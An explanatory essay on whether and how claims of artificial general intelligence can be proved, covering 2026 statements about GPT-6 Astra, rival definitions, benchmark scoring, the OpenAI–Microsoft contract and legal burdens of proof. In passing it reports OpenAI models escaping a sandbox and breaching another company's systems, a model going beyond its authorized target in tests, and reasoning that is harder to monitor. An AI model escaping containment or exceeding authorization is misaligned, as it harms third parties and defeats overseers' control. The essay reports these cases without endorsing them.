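# Why Claims of Artificial General Intelligence Are Hard to Prove

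## What is claimed when someone says AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, roughly human-level cognitive ability, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers dispute the exact meaning. In the 1990s, when AI was out of favor, a small community that still hoped to build thinking machines worked under the name AGI, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Building AGI is now the stated goal of several AI companies. An AGI claim is a statement that a particular system is, or is not, an AGI. In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the industry made such claims about the same model.

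On September 3 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. The Next Web, in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), quoted a blunter remark from the Washington Post, "I think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. In support, he wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (he gave the number as 300,000 in an earlier post, which he deleted). Revell (2026)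 added in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that another 400,000 were on the way. The number of chips measures the effort that went into a model, and only very indirectly what the model can do.

Brockman's claim is weaker than the headlines it produced. At the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he allowed that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive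 Yesterday?*, reads the "AGI era" as a claim about when people will later say a period began, not as a report that Astra passed a test for AGI. That reading fits Brockman's words, but it also means that hardly any observation in 2026 would refute him.

His company was more careful in writing. The body of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports dozens of scores but never calls the model an AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term," as Information Age noted in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

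Huang's September post has no such hedges and does not define AGI. It also does not mention the definition he used in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start and grow a technology business worth $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable, Fortune (2026) reported. Few AI researchers accept a billion-dollar company as the mark of AGI, but one could at least check whether such a company exists.

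Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions," which the consultancy Forrester quotes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does have one, because Nvidia sells AI chips. That is a good reason to want evidence for his claim, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

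The most systematic reply came on September 10 from the AGI Society, which publishes a journal and runs a conference on the subject. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded of both men's claims: "Neither statement specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold for AGI." The society then compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. In Alan Turing's Imitation Game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain. Nils Nilsson's employment test would require machines to do the jobs that people do for pay. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks and suggested that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

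For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the society's comparison uses evidence from earlier GPT models rather than Astra. The society also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on various other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Missing results do not in themselves count against Astra. The Wozniak Coffee Test, for instance, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Astra cannot do because it has no body. Whether that is a failure of general intelligence or a badly chosen test depends on how one defines AGI, and the society's view is that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

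### Four blanks

In AI, a model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers set during training, often many billions of them, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. On its own, it only turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output. To fill in a spreadsheet or attack a server, it needs other software, called a harness, which passes it the contents of the screen, carries out its commands and controls what it keeps in memory.

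The claim that a certain model broke into a certain test network is much smaller than Huang's. (In a similar real case, disclosed in July 2026 and recalled in Axios's launch story, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and breached the systems of the company Hugging Face.) One can ask of any such claim which system it is about, which property, over which tasks and by what standard. For the break-in claim, all four questions have answers. The system is one version of one model, with the tools that the testers gave it. The property is getting in without authorization, and the only task is this network. The standard is whether the model obtained files or privileges that only an intruder could have, which the testers can determine from the network's logs.

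If we ask the same questions about the claim "AGI has arrived," only the one about the system has anything like an answer. Huang named Astra, and Brockman named it as one candidate. But the name "Astra" covers different versions and setups. OpenAI ran its main security tests on the model without production safeguards, while the launched version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that a software flaw can be abused. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent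 scrutiny on September 10. The AGI Society rightly objects to crediting Astra with the combined abilities of OpenAI's systems.

Skeptics make the same mistake. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI." He described his own test, in which he sat "babysitting" GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

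Anyone who singles out Astra as AGI also needs to explain why, because a rival model scores higher on at least one broad index. OpenAI's own launch table lists Astra at 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

The property is harder to pin down, because people conflate at least four questions under the name AGI. One is how capable a system is, meaning how well it does a task. Another is how general it is, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do at all. Musser illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (systems that learn to predict text), which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or else are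 wondering whether the system has a soul or is conscious. Whether a system is conscious, or has any experience, is a separate question, and no score in OpenAI's launch post helps answer it.

Safety is also separate from an AGI claim, which concerns only capability and generality. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did, but OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. Neither result makes Astra more or less of an AGI.

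OpenAI has two definitions of AGI that might specify which tasks a system must do well. Its charter describes "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," and it has also defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans." Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned the second, vaguer definition in an interview with Information Age. She asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" and also under what conditions, and with what tools or memory. The charter's definition is closer to a list of tasks, since one could go through the jobs people do, although Johnson objects that "economically valuable" contains a hidden value judgment. OpenAI did not rely on the charter's definition at the launch, where one of its own benchmarks of economic work was missing, as TechRepublic pointed out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6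 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

The people who replied mostly used their own standards for AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he was confident an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra cannot. He may well be right, but neither Brockman nor Huang proposed matching every human ability as the standard. The list by Marcus and Brundage includes an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could write.

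Forrester reached the opposite conclusion and specified most of what it meant. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own in different domains, and that can teach itself new skills, work with people and other machines, and make the software tools it needs. In September 2026 it judged that Astra only just meets the first of its four stages. The criteria predate Astra by a year, so Forrester could not have fitted them to the result. But the first-stage criteria are undemanding. They describe a system that works effectively "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, and it is strange to call such a system general. Walsh and Forrester could agree about everything Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

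### From evidence to the claim

Most of the public evidence about Astra comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games built by the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games to establish how many actions a person needs, and it compares the number an AI takes with theirs. After Astra scored close to the maximum, the foundation wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

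That restraint is justified because an observation is evidence for a claim only when it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. Astra's result is much more probable from a system that quickly learns the rules of new games than from one that does not, so it is strong evidence that Astra learns them quickly. Nobody can estimate either probability for the claim "Astra is an AGI" until "AGI" is defined.

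One step in proving an AGI claim is therefore to replace "AGI" with a condition that a system could meet or fail. Fridman's billion-dollar company is one such condition, and Forrester's first stage is another. No amount of further testing on Astra would help anyone choose between them.

Even if the criterion is fixed, the tests cover only some of the tasks included in the claim. OpenAI's launch table has about forty rows and leaves out most of what people do with their minds. The scores are also uneven, with 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. How much the low scores weaken the claim depends on the task distribution, meaning the range of tasks the claim covers and how much each kind counts. Neither Brockman nor Huang specified this distribution.

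A high score does not prove the ability it is supposed to measure, since other things can also produce it. Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimization instead of general intelligence. OpenAI itself doubted Astra's perfect ExploitBench result, because the model might have been exposed to the old flaws in the test, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. Astra's continued lead suggests real skill. Its fall from 100% to 39% could mean that memory had inflated the first score or that the newer flaws are harder to exploit, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

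## Why the verdict depends on the definition

Two people came up with the term AGI independently and meant slightly different things by it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do essentially any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. His definition is mostly about what a machine can take over. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term to Ben Goertzel as a book title. Goertzel's book focused instead on systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems nobody had in mind when building them. Later authors have turned these and a few other ideas into definitions that people can try to apply to real systems.

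### What each definition counts

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Such work matters to nearly everyone, but it is less clear that the definition is about intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind, and can match people at things that nobody pays for.

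Small changes in wording also matter a great deal. Aguilera Briones cites survey forecasts in which experts put the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labor at 2116. Both are economic definitions, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The forecasts are old and not worth much now, but the 69-year gap between them is hard to explain except by the wording of the questions.

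Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* divides AGI into levels instead of setting a single threshold. It rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, and it treats autonomy separately. The levels are "emerging," "competent," "expert," "virtuoso" and "superhuman." A competent AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which is closest to what most earlier authors meant by AGI. The paper rated the leading chatbots of the time as "emerging AGI." In 2023, then, someone could cite it to argue that AGI existed, by counting the emerging level, or that it didn't, by requiring the competent level.

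In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to do the measuring. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give people and AI systems the same tasks, keep the tasks private so that no system could train on them, and report for each faculty what share of the people the system outperformed. The result is a profile rather than a single score, and the researchers don't specify what profile would count as AGI.

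The paper describes a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be. The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others, but it is still a small minority. A system that met this standard would be considerably more well-rounded than the typical person.

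*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and turns the human profile into a score. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. Gary Marcus, who complained that Huang had offered no definition, is one of the paper's 33 authors. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed it over the course of a century by working out which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Ten domains count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. The score leaves out physical skills and specialized job knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it does not directly predict automation.

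This list of ten differs from Google DeepMind's. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, whereas Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues count metacognition as a separate faculty, but Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for it. Burnell and colleagues would also compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished high school, which is presumably an easier standard than Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult. They criticize earlier attempts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking solid comparisons with human performance.

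François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He rejects the assumption, shared by all the definitions above, that it is a matter of how well a system performs. Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. Chollet's definition makes the first far more intelligent, though they would score the same on any test of their play. By the same definition, a high score that required vast amounts of training data counts for little. Critics worry that his puzzles, which are meant to isolate this efficiency, measure skill at one kind of puzzle. His defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and that people find them easy, so a system that fails them lacks a real ability. This is a reasonable argument for taking failure seriously, but it does less to show what passing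 would prove.

### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones checked one version of the claim that AGI is here against each family of definitions. In this version, current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It is a reconstruction of an argument common between 2023 and 2025, not a quotation, and the evidence used to judge it is from 2024 and 2025.

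| What counts as the achievement | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Better output than a person, task by task | Popular usage | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Taking over human work | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| A position on scales of performance and breadth | *Levels of AGI* | "Emerging," below competent AGI |
| A full profile of human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI |
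| Efficiency in learning new skills | Chollet | Not AGI |
| Nothing, because no single definition is possible or desirable | Critics of the concept | No verdict |

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "well-educated adult." On one reading, a system only has to outperform such an adult often enough on a set of selected tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues instead require it to match the adult across the whole range of mental abilities. The claim sounds as if it meets this broader standard, but the evidence for it covers only the selected tasks.

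Aguilera Briones picked the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and acknowledges this as the paper's main weakness. Each definition was marked low, partial or high on five criteria, such as whether competent people could agree on the result of a test and whether the definition specifies which humans a system has to match. No definition got top marks on all five. Other people might well mark the definitions differently, but no one has checked. The verdicts in the table depend much less on these marks, since several repeat what the researchers behind each definition had already published about the systems of the time.

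In 2025, the definitions gave different verdicts on the systems that people were arguing over. The paper sorted the definitions by what they count, so its finding that they count different things was to some extent built in, but the definitions could still have agreed about those systems. They may agree more in the future. For instance, the negative verdict under Chollet's definition relied on a 2025 competition whose best entry solved 24% of the puzzles, and Astra has since come close to the maximum score on a later ARC-AGI benchmark.

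Supporters of the claim reasonably reply that a system that already does most of what an educated adult is paid for shouldn't also have to form memories the way people do or solve odd puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that the reply has force, but classifies it as an argument for choosing one definition over another. That seems right, because a person could accept the reply in full without changing their mind about what any AI system can do.

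### Adding up a profile

Even people who agree on a definition can get different verdicts from the same data. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, the following scores out of 10:

| Domain | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |
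| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |

GPT-5's scores add up to 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4, from 2023. These numbers are now dated, and one can't infer Astra's profile from them, but they still show how much the verdict depends on the arithmetic.

Adding or averaging the scores assumes that a point gained in one domain, such as mathematics, makes up for a point lost in another, such as memory. A system that could never store a single memory would still score 90% if it had perfect marks in the other nine domains. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, so the weakest one can hold back the whole system.

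A geometric mean accounts for that objection. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, instead of adding them and dividing by ten. If any score is zero, the mean is zero, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage lowers its overall score from 57% to 0%. Using this mean assumes that a system completely lacking any one of the ten abilities has no general intelligence.

The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is 0% because it scored 0 for memory storage, but a general intelligence of zero is also hard to believe. Henry Molaison, a famous patient in neuroscience, lost most of his ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet his IQ afterward was still above average. He was badly disabled, but few people would say that his general intelligence was zero. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive near the bottom of the scale. If GPT-5 had scored 1 for memory storage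 instead of 0, its average would have risen from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to about 49%.

To avoid this problem, Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0%. (He also starts from an average of 58%, a point higher than the original.) But the result depends on which tiny number is used, and no test could tell a system with a millionth of an ability from one with a trillionth. With the original scores, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives about 15%, while a trillionth gives about 4%.

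Fourati's own measure is a compromise between the two rules. Both belong to a family of means with the formula ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p), where the s's are the ten scores and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati computes the mean for every p between −1 and 1 and averages the results. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

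He supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's score on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and a different range for p would have changed the 24%. But he is right more generally that an average hides the gaps in an AI system's abilities, which are just what one would want to know about. Averages work tolerably well for people because human abilities tend to go together, so a person with a high average seldom scores zero on any one ability, as AI systems do.

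Whether the memory score of zero belongs to GPT-5 depends on what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, so a harness that saved notes between sessions could raise the score without any change to the model. This is a bit like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when given a calculator, and they admit that it is awkward.

The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as an AGI under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. They set the threshold at 100%, and every mean in the family gives 100% only when all ten scores are perfect. The choice does affect how far a system appears to be from that threshold. It would also affect the verdict if someone lowered the threshold to, say, 90%, since a system that cannot form memories could then pass under the arithmetic mean. There is some pressure to lower it,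 because it's doubtful that most well-educated adults would get a perfect score.

### Vague, ambiguous or contested

A word can fail to settle a case for different reasons. "Bald" is vague because there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. "Bank" is ambiguous because it can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, so someone who asks whether there is a bank nearby needs to say which they mean. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a third problem with words like "art" and "democracy," which he called essentially contested concepts. People who understand these concepts still disagree about where they apply, because calling something art or a democracy also praises it, and they care about different merits.

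The term AGI is vague. "Most economically valuable work" could mean 51% or 90%, and nobody can say exactly how educated a well-educated adult is. If this were the only problem, people could fix it by agreeing on a cutoff, as countries do when they set a legal age of adulthood.

The term "AGI" is also ambiguous. The definitions by Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet refer to different things. "They are three quantities," as Aguilera Briones puts it, and no cutoff on one will settle a question about another. People can avoid this confusion by saying which meaning they intend. In principle, everyone could replace the word with terms like "work-AGI" and "learning-AGI", and many of their disagreements would disappear.

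It is harder to say whether AGI is essentially contested. Adopting the separate words probably wouldn't satisfy everyone, because the word "AGI" brings prestige, investment and attention, and people would keep fighting over who gets to use it. This suggests that the dispute is not only about meanings. Aguilera Briones stops short of calling the concept essentially contested, partly because Gallie required the disputants to share an original example that they all recognize. Human beings may qualify as that example, since every definition in the paper's collection uses people as the standard of comparison. If AGI is contested in Gallie's sense, more test results will not end the argument.

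Even a vague word can have clear cases. A man with no hair is bald, wherever the boundary lies. Likewise, we don't need an exact definition of AGI to see that a chess program isn't one and that a machine that could do everything any person can do would be one.

This is a correct reply to vagueness, and it rules out the argument that no AGI claim can be true because the term has no sharp edge. It works less well against ambiguity, because a system can be far past the boundary in one sense of the term and still fall short in another. GPT-5, for example, got nearly full marks for general knowledge and a zero for storing memories. To be a clear case of AGI without qualification, a system would have to be well past the line on every definition that people seriously use. Some people argue that the best current systems have got that far. This is the right kind of argument, but it needs evidence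 under each definition, however strong the result under any one of them.

### A contract that needed an answer

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract whose terms depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI announced in July 2019 that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in the company (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about these terms because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

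The contract became public years later as an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," which is almost word for word the charter's definition. This is fairly clear as a statement of what OpenAI hoped to build, but worryingly vague as a contract term. A judge would have to decide which jobs count, how many of them make up "most," how good the work must be and whether a person may supervise it, which nobody had to settle while AGI was a fantasy.

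In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI. Under the agreement, which The Information uncovered in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the older wording about commercially valuable work, so a system would apparently have had to meet both conditions.

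A sum of money is much easier to check than "most economically valuable work," although a system's *ability* to generate profits still has to be forecast. But the profit test has almost no connection with intelligence. Apple makes roughly $100 billion in profit a year, largely by selling phones, while a machine that outperformed every human worker would fail the test if competition drove its price down to cost. The number makes more sense as a commercial term, because it protected the early investors, including Microsoft, from losing their rights before OpenAI had the means to pay them in full.

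In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The announcement did not name the experts or specify the test they would use. Such a panel can settle a dispute between the two companies because both have agreed beforehand to accept its answer, but people outside the contract have no reason to accept it unless the experts explain their reasoning well.

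The companies also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on the verdict. Its rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its research rights would end in 2030 if the panel had not verified AGI by then. Meanwhile, both chief executives publicly dismissed the concept. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" and Microsoft's Satya Nadella calling claims to an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking."

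In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, but two months later they seem to have dropped both. OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on April 27. Under these terms, Microsoft's license runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, while Aguilera Briones cautions that the public documents do not show why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has any role. Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract supports Willison's inference.

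The two companies went from a definition to a profit figure, then to a panel, and finally to a date, 2030. The date has no connection to AGI, but anyone can check whether it has arrived, and the companies, with billions of dollars at stake, apparently preferred it.

### A court, a bet and a new test

A court almost had to answer the question as well. In February 2024 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company, Altman and Brockman. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked a San Francisco court to rule that GPT-4 was an AGI and that Microsoft's license therefore did not cover it. His evidence included GPT-4's scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE (a graduate admissions test), and its 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete)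 version" of an AGI, although the word "incomplete" weakens the quotation as support for his claim.

Musk also claimed that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave the same model 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning. The two claims are unlikely to both be true if "reasoning" means the same thing in each, so a judge would have had to choose a meaning before looking at any evidence. Musk also argued that OpenAI's new board lacked the expertise to decide whether the company had reached AGI, but a court may not have had more.

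A later complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, extended the request to GPT-4o and other successors. But the 2026 trial was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. The Information reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors, "this isn't a technical case." *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims for that reason, so the verdict is not evidence either way about GPT-4.

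People who make bets have the same problem as people who sign contracts, and they tend to solve it with a list. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks as the terms of a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Some are fairly easy to check, such as turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. Others, such as making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, require expert judgment, possibly decades later. The tasks that are easiest to check are also the ones that a specialized system could pass without being general. The rule that eight successes are enough is another way to combine a profile into a single result. It allows two complete failures, whereas a single score of zero would make a geometric mean zero. But great strength in one task can't make up for failure in another, as it could in an arithmetic mean.

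Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, proposed a different test in January 2026 and called it the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely with a computer, an internet connection and ordinary software. For example, the AI might train as a call center operator and then answer calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled professional.

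Because the judge invents the job, developers cannot prepare for known questions, as they can with a published benchmark. The test also includes some learning, which Chollet would want, and real work, as in OpenAI's charter. But a judge who chooses call center work may reach the opposite verdict on the same system from one who chooses bookkeeping. Each can check whether the system did the job, but someone would still have to decide which jobs, and how many, it must pass to be called general.

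## What a burden of proof is and who bears it

A burden of proof is the obligation to supply evidence for a claim, and if the evidence falls short, the claim fails. Even if everyone agreed on one definition of AGI and on the jobs a system would have to do to meet it, the evidence about any real system would be incomplete, and people would have to decide how to treat the claim that it is AGI in the meantime. Courts have the most developed rules on burdens of proof because judges must decide cases even when the facts remain unclear.

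### Two burdens and a standard

In *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, Solum (1994) separates several things that lawyers call the "burden of proof." The burden of production is the duty to put an issue before the court, in practice by offering some evidence on it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides the issue. It includes a standard of proof, which is how good the evidence has to be, and the risk of nonpersuasion, which means that the party with the burden loses the issue if the evidence doesn't meet that standard.

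*A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) uses the example of a man who claims that he has a contract with a woman. He has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion for the basic facts, that he made an offer and that she accepted it. If he has no evidence of either, the judge can rule against him without asking a jury. He needs only a small amount of evidence at this stage, which some courts call a "scintilla." If he provides it, the jury must still find it more probable than not that there was an offer and an acceptance. If the woman replies that she was insane when she accepted, she is claiming an exception to the usual rule about contracts, and she has both burdens for it. She therefore loses on that point if the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced.

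In criminal cases the two burdens can fall on different people. A man on trial for murder who pleads self-defense has to produce some evidence of it. Once he has, the prosecution must persuade the jury beyond a reasonable doubt that he did not act in self-defense. Who has the burden of proof therefore depends on which burden is meant and on which issue.

Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden, which no judge assigns. At any point in a trial, each side has to guess whether it would lose if no more evidence were presented, and a side that expects to lose needs to find more. This burden can shift between the sides many times. When people say that an impressive benchmark result has shifted the burden of proof to the skeptics, they usually mean the tactical burden. The result may make it unwise for skeptics to say nothing, but whoever claims AGI still has to persuade others that the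 claim is true.

Standards of proof vary with the type of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains how some scholars translate the American standards into probabilities. Most civil cases require a "preponderance of the evidence," or a probability above 0.5. "Clear and convincing evidence," for weightier matters such as committing someone to a hospital against their will, might be 0.75 to 0.8. "Beyond a reasonable doubt," the criminal standard, might be 0.95, although courts have avoided giving a number. A jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and he later lost a civil suit over the same killings. The verdicts are consistent because the civil suit had a lower standard of proof.

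A jury can also acquit a defendant without believing that the defendant is innocent. Prakken and Sartor point out that when a party fails to meet its burden of persuasion, the person deciding is not convinced that the claim is true, but need not be convinced that it is false. Likewise, someone can reject Huang's claim for lack of proof without concluding that Astra is not an AGI.

Huang's September post, which offered only a number of chips as support, would probably not have met the burden of production. The results in OpenAI's launch post easily meet it under several definitions of AGI, but whether they are persuasive is still an open question.

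Solum is mainly interested in what burdens of proof are for. If a jury is certain what happened, the burden makes no difference, so he treats it as a rule for deciding when people are uncertain. He divides uncertainty into risk, where people can at least estimate the probabilities, and ignorance, where they can't.

He illustrates the difference with two stories about missing evidence. In one, a woman tells her friends that she has left all her money to one of her two sons. After her death, a servant sees one son, Tom, read the will and burn it. Without a will, Tom gets half. He is unlikely to have burned a will that gave him everything, so it probably favored his brother, and a court that presumes this will usually be right. In the other, a company shreds its old files on a routine schedule, a few days before a rival sues it. Nobody knows what was in them. A court can presume that the files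 would have hurt the company or leave the burden on the rival, but it has no reason to think either choice is more accurate. It has to choose on other grounds, such as giving companies a reason to keep their files, or the fairness of making the party who destroyed the evidence suffer for it.

Solum objects to dealing with ignorance by giving every possibility the same probability, because the answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For a new model, "AGI" and "not AGI" would each get a probability of one half, while the five levels in Google DeepMind's scheme would each get one fifth.

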